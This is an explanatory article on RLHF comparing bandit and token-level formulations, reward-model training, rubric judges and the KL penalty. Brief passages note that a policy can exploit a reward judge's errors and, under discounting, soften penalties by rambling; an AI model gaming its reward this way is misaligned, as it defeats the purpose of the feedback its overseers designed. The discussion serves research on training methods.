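# Bandit and Sequential Reward Formulations in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

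## The RLHF pipeline and the two ways to describe it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model using people's judgements of its outputs. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. In a game, the reward can be the score, but nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for a helpful answer or a good summary. In RLHF, people therefore compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and those predictions serve as the reward. The method became widely known through chatbots such as ChatGPT.

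Researchers describe the reinforcement-learning part of RLHF in two ways. In the bandit formulation, a language model's whole response is one action and earns one score. In the sequential formulation, the model takes a series of actions, usually one for each word or piece of a word, and each action may earn its own reward. Papers use both descriptions, sometimes for the same training run, and the difference is partly wording and partly substance.

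### From tokens to a trained policy

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, until it picks a special end marker. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

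$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, including the end marker. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The policy $\pi$ is the language model.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example of the full pipeline. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which had been trained to predict the next token of internet text. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts then raised the probability that the model gave to such responses. The resulting model was the starting policy for everything that followed, and a frozen copy of it became the reference model, from which the policy should not move far.

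Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, which is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training raises that number for the responses people preferred and lowers it for the others. The rankings are noisy because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

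In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy responded to about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels, and the reward model scored the responses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then updated the policy, making actions more likely when they turned out better than expected and limiting how far the policy moved in one update. A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), lowered the reward when the policy gave its responses more probability than the reference model did. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

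Fine-tuning on examples and fitting the reward model are ordinary supervised learning. Only the reinforcement-learning step requires deciding what counts as an action.

### One response, written out twice

A contextual bandit is a learning problem that runs in rounds. In each round, the learner sees a context, picks one action and receives a reward for it. The learner never finds out what reward the other actions would have brought, and its choice does not affect the next context. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) explains that the name comes from a gambler who pulls the arms of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") without knowing which pays best. In RLHF, the context is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the reward is the reward model's score.

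A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each pair of state and action, and a distribution of starting states. Actions can affect later rewards as well as immediate ones, so a good action may earn nothing at once but lead to a state from which high rewards can be reached. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

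Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, spell out the version for text. The starting state is the prompt, and each later state is the prompt plus all tokens so far. An action is the choice of the next token. The transition rule appends that token, so it involves no chance. The episode, one complete run from a starting state to a final one, ends with the end marker. The Markov condition holds trivially because the state contains the whole text.

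In an invented example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the response is "It is Sydney", and the reward model gives the response −1.2. As a bandit problem, this is one step in which the question is the context, "It is Sydney" plus the end marker is the action, and −1.2 is the reward. As an MDP, it takes four steps if each word counts as one token, one for each word and one for the end marker.

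| Step | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | "It" | 0 |
| 2 | the question, "It" | "is" | 0 |
| 3 | the question, "It is" | "Sydney" | 0 |
| 4 | the question, "It is Sydney" | end marker | −1.2 |

The reward here is a terminal reward because it arrives only at the last step. If several steps earned rewards, the reward would be dense. The mistake in this response is "Sydney", but the reward of −1.2 is given at the end marker, one step later. Working out which actions earned a reward is called credit assignment. This problem arises inside the response only in the sequential formulation, because the bandit formulation treats the whole response as one action.

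### How the two vocabularies came together

The bandit vocabulary entered text generation through machine translation. Sokolov and colleagues designed their system for users who can judge how good a translation is but cannot supply a correct one. The system drew one translation, received one score for it and adjusted its weights. They distinguished this from earlier reinforcement-learning work on language, which modelled a sequence of states with an action and a reward at each. They simulated the user's score with BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation that the learner never saw. With this feedback, a system first trained on European Parliament proceedings improved its BLEU score on news commentary from 0.258 to 0.271, compared with 0.285 for a system trained on full translations from the news domain.

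Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, extended the idea to neural networks. They described the earlier method as reinforcement learning on an MDP with only one state, which is a bandit.

In the same year, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, used the same kind of feedback but modeled translation as an MDP with one action per word. They did this because a single rating shows how good a translation is but not where its mistakes are. For a sentence of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ possible outputs, and the learner can test only one. They first used a critic, a second network that predicts future reward, to estimate the value of every possible next word. This failed, which they blamed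 partly on the reward arriving only after the translation was complete. A critic that estimated the value of the unfinished translation worked. The word "bandit" in their title therefore refers to the feedback, while the algorithm is sequential.

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) moved to feedback from real people. Sixteen raters scored 800 translations on a five-point scale, and another fourteen compared the translations in pairs. The researchers trained a small network to predict the ratings. This network already served as a reward model, since they then trained the translation system on its predictions, and the system gained more than one BLEU point.

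The other line of descent runs through video games and simulated robots, where nobody would think of a whole run as one action. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. Their reward model $\hat r$ gave a number to each single step, that is, to one observation $o_t$ and one action $a_t$. To connect steps with clips, they assumed that the chance of someone's preferring clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ depends on the summed rewards:

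$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

The policy then learned to maximise the sum of predicted step rewards, even though no person had judged a step. People compared clips nearly as fast as single frames, and the clip comparisons were considerably more useful. The paper is now a standard reference for RLHF, although Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it used the older term "preference-based reinforcement learning".

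Two years later the method reached large language models, and the reward was no longer summed over steps. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained a reward model $r(x,y)$ to score whole continuations of a text, using people's choices of the best of four. People preferred the continuations of a model tuned with 5,000 such choices to the original model's 86% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the same approach to summaries of Reddit posts. Each time step in training was one token, but the reward model scored only complete summaries and gave no reward at the steps in between.

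InstructGPT inherited this arrangement. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "the environment is a bandit environment". This environment presents a prompt, receives a response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. They also added a KL penalty at each token and trained with PPO, using a value function (also called a critic) to predict the reward still to come.

Later authors have described the same pipeline in opposite terms. Rafailov and colleagues write that standard RLHF works in a token-level MDP. They use the term "bandit" only for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) makes the same distinction. Rafailov and colleagues also note "an interesting contradiction" in classical RLHF, which treats reward learning as a bandit problem but optimises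 the reward token by token.

### Why the two descriptions value every policy alike

The bandit and sequential descriptions are mathematically consistent when transitions are deterministic and the only reward is terminal, because both assign every policy the same expected reward.

Write $\rho(x)$ for the probability of drawing prompt $x$ and $R(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$. The expected reward in the bandit formulation is

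$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \rho(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

In the sequential formulation, the probability of a complete episode is the product of $\rho(x)$, the token probabilities, and the transition probabilities. Appending a token has only one possible result, so every transition has probability 1. The token probabilities multiply to $\pi(y\mid x)$ by the definition of a language model, so the episode has probability $\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$. Every reward before the last is 0, so the total reward is $R(x,y)$. Multiplying each episode's total reward by its probability and summing over all episodes gives the same expression for $J(\pi)$.

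If a policy always opens with "It is", then continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time, for a score of 2.0, and with "Sydney" 30% of the time, for a score of −1.2, its expected reward is $0.7\times 2.0-0.3\times 1.2=1.04$ under either description. The sequential formulation also assigns a value to unfinished text. "It is" has a value of 1.04, and adding "Sydney" lowers it to −1.2. A critic tries to estimate these intermediate values, which the bandit formulation does not define.

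If two functions of the policy are equal everywhere, they have the same maximum and the same gradient. In *One Framework to Rule Them All*, Cai (2025) derives the equality for the gradient, which training follows. Cai starts from the general formula for the gradient in an MDP, substitutes deterministic transitions and arrives at the formula from bandit machine translation. Cai concludes that a full response is better seen as a single action, and attributes a common misconception to the fact that the RLHF objective can look just like that of full reinforcement learning. The algebra supports the equality but does not settle which view is better, because it concerns the exact gradient, an average over all possible responses that no training run computes.

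The equality also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Many reinforcement-learning problems set it below 1 and multiply a reward by $\gamma$ for every step of delay. With a terminal reward, this would shrink a response's score according to its length. At $\gamma=0.99$, a score keeps about four-fifths of its value after 20 tokens and little more than an eighth after 200. A long answer would then earn less than an equally good short one, and a policy could soften a negative score by rambling. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both set $\gamma=1$, which removes the problem. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that virtually all RLHF implementations use $\gamma=1$, because the reward is for the completion as a whole and there is no principled reason to weight its tokens differently.

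The proof does not require the reward to be purely terminal. With $\gamma=1$, any token rewards that sum to $R(x,y)$ for every response give the same $J(\pi)$. The same holds for a per-token KL penalty, because the token penalties sum to the penalty on the whole response.

The choice of formulation can still affect the feedback and the learned reward. The proof takes $R$ as given, but a person who marks "Sydney" as the error supplies information that a ranking of whole answers lacks. A model that scores steps is also a different function from one that scores whole responses, and after training on a limited number of comparisons, the two may disagree about new text.

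Crediting the whole response also adds noise. Suppose that the policy in the example sometimes opens with "That is" instead of "It is", with no effect on what follows. An update that credits the whole response in proportion to its score minus the average will lower the probability of that opening with a strength of 2.24 when the answer is "Sydney", and raise it with a strength of 0.96 when the answer is "Canberra". Because these answers occur 30% and 70% of the time, the changes cancel on average, but a batch of a few samples leaves a remainder that makes the opening more or less likely. A perfect critic would give the opening no credit or blame in any sample. A real critic is imperfect, so it removes some of this noise but adds errors of its own.

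Finally, the episode may continue after the response. If a user replies or a search tool returns a result, the next state depends on more than the policy's tokens, and the transition probabilities do not drop out. A single action fixed in advance cannot take account of a later reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the absence of such transitions as one difference between RLHF and standard reinforcement learning, because in the usual RLHF setup the model's completion does not determine the next prompt. Lambert expects that even discounting may become relevant again for models that use tools over many steps.

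### Five choices that share one label

Much of the disagreement over whether RLHF is a bandit problem comes from using "bandit" for five separate design choices: the unit people judge, the unit the reward model scores, the unit the optimiser credits, the unit the KL penalty applies to, and when the episode ends.

Already in the work of Christiano and colleagues, raters judged whole clips while the reward model scored individual steps. Scoring smaller units than people judge adds no human information. If a clip of three steps has a total reward of 3, the step rewards could be 1, 1 and 1 or 0, 0 and 3, and the comparison formula fits both equally well. The choice between them depends on the other clips in the data and on how the reward model generalises.

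The credited unit is the stretch of text that receives its own advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Lambert distinguishes the token-level view from the bandit view mainly by this unit. PPO with a critic computes a separate advantage for every token. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simpler algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt. It computes each response's advantage as its score minus the average score of the others, and applies that advantage to every token in the response.

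Methods do not always apply the KL penalty at the same level as they assign credit. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token. RLOO sums it over the response and subtracts the total from the score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is related to RLOO and often used to train models to reason, assigns credit to the response as a whole but typically keeps a separate KL term for each token.

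A training run can credit individual tokens and still end each episode after one response, as InstructGPT's did. An episode could also be a long conversation in which each message is one action.

| System | Unit judged | Unit scored | Unit credited | KL penalty toward a reference model | Episode ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues (2017) | translation (simulated user) | translation | translation | none | one translation |
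| Nguyen and colleagues | translation (simulated user) | translation | word | none | one translation |
| Christiano and colleagues | clip of 1–2 seconds | step | step | none | a run of many steps |
| Ouyang and colleagues | response | response | token | per token | one response |
| RLOO with a reward model | response | response | response | per response | one response |
| GRPO with a reward model | response | response | response | per token | one response |

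InstructGPT's row shows how its environment can be a bandit while its optimiser is sequential. The table also helps in interpreting experiments, because replacing PPO with RLOO changes both the credited unit and the handling of the KL penalty, and also removes the critic. If the new model is better, that result alone cannot show which change was responsible, or whether people should judge whole responses or parts of them.

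## Training a reward model on whole responses

In the bandit formulation, the reward model gives each finished response a single score, and the policy learns about people's judgements only through these scores. A single formula describes most of the method for producing them.

### From rankings to scores

After people compare the supervised fine-tuned model's responses to a set of prompts, researchers build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model, often a copy of the fine-tuned one. A language model computes a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that depends on that token and everything before it. The last layer normally turns a hidden state into one score for each vocabulary entry, and these scores determine the next-token probabilities. The reward model instead has a scalar head, a small layer that turns a hidden state into a single number. In the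 usual design, as Lambert describes it, the head takes as input only the hidden state at the end marker, the one position that depends on the complete response.

At first the head's numbers mean nothing. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, ties them to people's choices. It gives each item $a$ a positive strength $p_a$, and the probability that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ is $a$'s share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any number, positive or negative:

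$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{p_a}{p_a+p_b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{r_b-r_a}}=\sigma(r_a-r_b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano and colleagues used the same formula for their video clips, with a sum of step rewards where this one has a single score. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice a person actually made. If $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the other one, then

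$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores the preferred response at 1.2 and the other at 0.3. The strengths are $e^{1.2}\approx 3.32$ and $e^{0.3}\approx 1.35$, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of $3.32/(3.32+1.35)$, or about 71%, and the loss is $-\ln 0.71\approx 0.34$. If the person had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.24. A model that scored both responses equally would have a loss of 0.69 whichever response the person chose.

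Each training step widens or narrows the gap between the two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response the person rejected. This probability is 0.29 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. Surprising comparisons, including mislabelled ones, therefore change the model most.

The formula ignores how strongly someone preferred a response. Annotators often record this, but according to Lambert most projects discard it. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the score gap in the formula. If an annotator rated one response 5 and the other 2, the margin could be 3. The gap of 0.9 in the example would then produce a loss of 2.2 and a strong push to separate the scores further. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin because it helped less at larger scale. Another variant fits the probability of a complete ranking at once and reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are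 only two responses. Lambert judges that none of these changes has become standard.

### InstructGPT's reward model

InstructGPT's contractors ranked several responses at once because this was faster than judging separate pairs. A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine implies 36. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling these comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, since each response appeared in as many as eight of them. They fixed this by grouping all the comparisons for a prompt together and averaging their losses. The model then processed each response only once, and its accuracy on new comparisons improved.

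"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" used reward models with 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. This saved computation, and training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable. The paper also tested whether the scores reflected more than the tastes of the particular contractors who ranked the responses. It split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings from four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the fifth group 69.6% of the time.

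Those figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another, which was 72.6%. A model could score higher than that by learning the majority's view, since individuals sometimes depart from it. If all comparisons were equally hard and people's departures were independent, 72.6% agreement would mean that each contractor sided with the majority about 84% of the time, and a perfect model of the majority would match individual contractors' choices equally often. If some comparisons were unanimous and the rest were toss-ups, the best possible accuracy would be 72.6%. The agreement rate alone therefore shows only that the InstructGPT reward model was somewhere between nearly perfect and 12 points short of the best possible accuracy.

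### Judges, rubrics and the single score

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) groups current reward models into scalar models (such as InstructGPT's), prompted judges, and generative reward models. A prompted judge is an off-the-shelf language model given two responses and instructions for comparing them. A generative reward model is trained for the task and writes an assessment before giving its verdict.

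Some generative models work from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response to a given prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

Here $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. For the question about Australia's capital, a rubric might give 3 points for naming Canberra and 1 point for a complete sentence. "It is Sydney" would earn 1 point out of 4. A person reading the rubric scores can see what went wrong, but the policy receives only the total. Even the separate scores do not assign credit to tokens, because the rubric divides the judgement by criterion rather than by position in the text.

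A model needs its own training to apply a rubric reliably. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) used several frontier models to score sample responses on every criterion and kept the median scores. It then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to reproduce those medians in a valid format, without supervising the model's written reasoning.

It is unclear whether the extra text improves judgements. Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks, and results from 2026 partly support this. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports averages on three benchmarks of 90.3 for the scalar model Skywork, 87.2 for its own method of learning rubrics, and 87.0 for a judge without rubrics. The rubric method beat Skywork on precise instructions, 81.9 to 64.1, but scored much lower on safety. Poor rubrics can make a judge worse. In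 *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), one judge averaged 56.5 on the benchmark RewardBench 2 without rubrics and 51.3 with rubrics it had generated.

All these models adapt poorly to what a particular user wants. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected sets of four responses in different styles and wrote prompts that each suited only one of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best pairwise score among 24 reward models was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The scalar model that achieved it ranked the right response first of four 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Zhou and Li rephrased the prompts, scalar models combined accuracy with stable rankings better than generative models did.

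A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of judge for creative writing, one that reasoned before choosing between two stories and one that answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size tested. They then used the judges to train policies with a form of DPO in which the policy keeps writing new pairs for the judge to label. In seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once produced the better peak policy. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the result, and the final ratings came from a larger AI judge trained on Reddit votes. Still, accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to a judge's usefulness once the policy began to change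 and exploit the judge's errors.

### Why whole responses are easy to judge

Researchers keep scoring whole responses largely because people know how to judge a finished response. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, describes researchers turning to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when asking which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. A reader can answer such questions without being able to say why. Comparing two half-finished poems is much harder, and *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that most preference datasets contain no comparisons of unfinished text.

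Whole-response labels also take little effort to collect. An annotator reads two answers and picks the better one, whereas labeling individual passages requires deciding where each passage starts, what is good or bad about it, and how much it matters.

The least obvious advantage of a whole-response score is that it requires no theory of how the parts of a text combine. Suppose a medical answer contains the sentences "Take the tablets with food" and "Take the tablets on an empty stomach". Either might be good advice for some drug, but together they are useless. A method that scored each sentence in isolation and added the results could not represent the contradiction. A model that scores steps can represent it only if the model is given the earlier text and someone or something decides which sentence should lose points, a decision that a single score for the response does not require.

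### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison of two responses has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information. A ranking of nine responses carries more, but it gives at most about 18.5 bits even though it implies 36 pairwise comparisons, because nine responses can be ordered in only 362,880 ways. Even if the contractors had ranked nine responses for every one of InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts, all their rankings would have fit in 80 kilobytes. Identifying which one of 200 tokens spoiled a response would take another 7.6 bits, which an ordinary comparison does not supply.

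A preference between whole responses doesn't identify which parts were good or bad, and this can mislead the reward model. Suppose one answer explains a treaty well but gets its date wrong, while another has the right date but a muddled explanation. If annotators prefer the first, the loss raises the score of the whole answer, including the wrong date. The model can learn that the date was a fault only from other comparisons, in which responses with wrong dates lose. Researchers can try to infer token rewards from many such comparisons, or ask people to label spans and steps directly.

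The loss also doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. In the worked example, scores of 6.2 and 5.3 would have given the same 71% and the same loss of 0.34 as 1.2 and 0.3. Because every comparison is between responses to one prompt, the scores for each prompt could be shifted by a different constant without changing the loss. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores by one constant so that the contractors' own example responses averaged zero, but a single shift cannot make scores comparable across prompts, so a score of 1.2 for a poem and 0.3 for a proof does not show that the poem is better.

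Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the best policy, because it shifts the expected reward by an amount the policy cannot influence. The constant can still add noise to training if the algorithm compares scores across prompts. Subtracting RLOO's leave-one-out average cancels it exactly.

Partial responses are a more serious gap. The scalar head will produce a number at any token, but the number after "It is" need not measure the quality of the answer so far. Rashid and colleagues proved that a model which minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on full responses may give partial responses any scores, because the loss does not depend on those scores. In their example, a model scores every unfinished text at zero and gives the whole reward at the last token. It fits the comparisons perfectly, but anyone who used it to steer a language model token by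 token would get no guidance until the last token.

The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network's scores for unfinished text will usually be related to its scores for finished text, because the same weights produce both. The problem still occurs in practice. Rashid and colleagues found that a reward model trained on both partial and full responses steered text generation better than one trained only on full responses.

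The right score for a partial response is not obvious. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes using the score of its best possible completion. For "It is" in the earlier example, that would be 2.0, the score of the answer "Canberra", whereas PPO's critic is trained to predict the average, 1.04. Standard RLHF avoids the question by using the reward model to score only finished responses, although Ouyang and colleagues initialized their critic, which scores unfinished responses, from the reward model's weights.

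### The case for marking tokens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought that whole-text labels made the task needlessly hard in the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI. In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist separated two ideas in that work. The first was to collect people's preferences between samples of text. The second was a way to train a language model to produce samples that score highly as a whole, which would work with any score, not just one based on preferences. This method was needed because the reward model rates all the tokens together, while fine-tuning requires a rating for each token.

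In a longer post, nostalgebraist developed this into an argument. A language model produces one token at a time, so training can ultimately only change next-token probabilities. People can often point to the exact place where they want those probabilities changed. Someone who reads "Paris, the capital of Canada" in a draft wants "Canada" to be less likely after "Paris, the capital of". Ranking the draft below another one records only a judgment of the whole text, and reinforcement learning must then use many samples to infer which token was the problem. Nostalgebraist suggested that annotators could simply select the bad token and training could lower its probability directly. Nostalgebraist conceded that OpenAI's approach made sense if people could not judge single tokens, but saw no particular reason to think they couldn't.

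One commenter replied that the proposal would still need a model to turn people's marks into a training signal, and that it sounded like OpenAI's method with a horizon of 1, where each token is credited only with its immediate reward. nostalgebraist agreed that some versions would look like that, but said that shortening the horizon alone would break OpenAI's method. Because the only reward comes at the end, every token except the last would earn nothing, and the policy would match the original model until its final token. The commenter agreed. Instead, nostalgebraist wanted to change where the rewards arrive, which requires different labels or a different reward model.

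Another participant had tried OpenAI's earlier method on music written as text, and attributed the poor results to a reward model that had not learned the subtle qualities the ratings were meant to convey. That fits the complaint about compression, since a model that gets one bit per comparison needs many comparisons to learn subtle preferences. The participant also thought larger reward models could help without any change to the labels, because they learn more from each comparison.

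The argument for marking individual tokens is strongest for errors like "Paris, the capital of Canada", but even there the wrong token depends on the subject of the text. "Canada" is the first wrong token in a text about Paris, but in an article about Canada the mistake is "Paris". An annotator who marks "Canada" in that article teaches the model to write "Paris, the capital of France" where neither Paris nor France belongs.

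Qualities of the whole text are harder to mark. In a later comment in the LessWrong discussion, Logan Zoellner quoted an OpenAI model's summary of *Frankenstein* and called it extremely accurate but not what the book is about, because it recounts the plot and misses the moral about an overeager scientist meddling with powers he cannot control. The summary also has a stranger "rescued from a drifting sledge by Mary Shelley", who wrote the novel and does not appear in it. An annotator could quickly mark "Mary Shelley" as an error, but there is no token to mark for the missing moral. The annotator could object to the end marker because the summary stopped too soon, but a longer plot summary would still miss the moral. A reader who compares this summary with one that includes the moral can record the difference with a single click.

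In principle, a score for the whole text implies how much each token raised or lowered the expected final score. A reader can judge this at a glance for "Sydney", but for the third sentence of the *Frankenstein* summary it depends on everything the model might have written next, which no annotator can determine from the text.

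## The KL penalty toward the reference model

The KL penalty helps preserve qualities that the reward model's scores may miss, such as fluent and varied writing. As long as each episode is one response, applying the penalty to the whole response or to each token leads to the same best policy, though the calculations differ.

### KL divergence and its direction

The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$, it is

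$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The logarithm is positive for responses that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does, and negative for those it makes less likely. The sum averages this logarithm over responses, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The average is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models give every response the same probability. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

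Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A policy that always answers C has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.1)\approx 2.30$ nats from the reference model. Swapping the two models in the formula makes the result infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to A and B, which the reference model can produce.

RLHF normally uses the reverse KL, which puts the policy first. It heavily penalises responses that are rare under the reference model, but the penalty for dropping common ones is fairly small. A policy that never answers A and keeps B and C in their original proportions has a reverse KL of only 0.92 nats. The forward KL, which puts the reference model first, heavily penalises dropping responses. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions by training a small Qwen3 model on mathematical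 reasoning. The reverse KL worked better, probably because the forward KL kept the model's choices more random than was useful for mathematics. The result might differ for tasks that reward variety.

### The objective and its best policy

The regularised objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

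The coefficient $\beta$ is the price of one nat, in units of reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of which policy maximises this objective. Multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the total $Z$ so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

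Taking the logarithm of this definition and solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting that into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. If a network cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly, maximising the objective means finding the policy it can represent that has the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$.

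Let the rewards for A, B and C be 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At $\beta=1$ the weights sum to 2.154, and dividing each weight by this sum gives the optimal probabilities. B is the most likely response even though C has twice its reward, because C has so little probability under the reference model. Halving $\beta$ makes C the most likely.

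The optimum at $\beta=1$ has an expected reward of 1.064 and a divergence of 0.297, so the objective is 0.767. The reference model has zero divergence and an objective of 0.5. Always answering C gives the full reward of 2 but has a divergence of 2.303, so the objective is −0.303.

The size of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving $\beta$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. With an unscaled Bradley–Terry reward model and $\beta=1$, this factor equals the predicted odds that a person prefers the first response to the second. If the reward model predicts that people prefer the first response 71% of the time, the factor is about 2.5 at $\beta=1$ and about 8,100 at $\beta=0.1$.

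DPO inverts the formula for the KL-regularized optimal policy to express the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, then substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels, and DPO can train the policy directly on comparisons.

### The penalty as a sum over tokens

The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum:

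$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$. Averaging the left side over the policy's responses gives the response-level KL. On the right, hold $s_t$ fixed and average over the next token. The result is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at $s_t$. Averaging over the texts that the policy writes then gives the chain rule:

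$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

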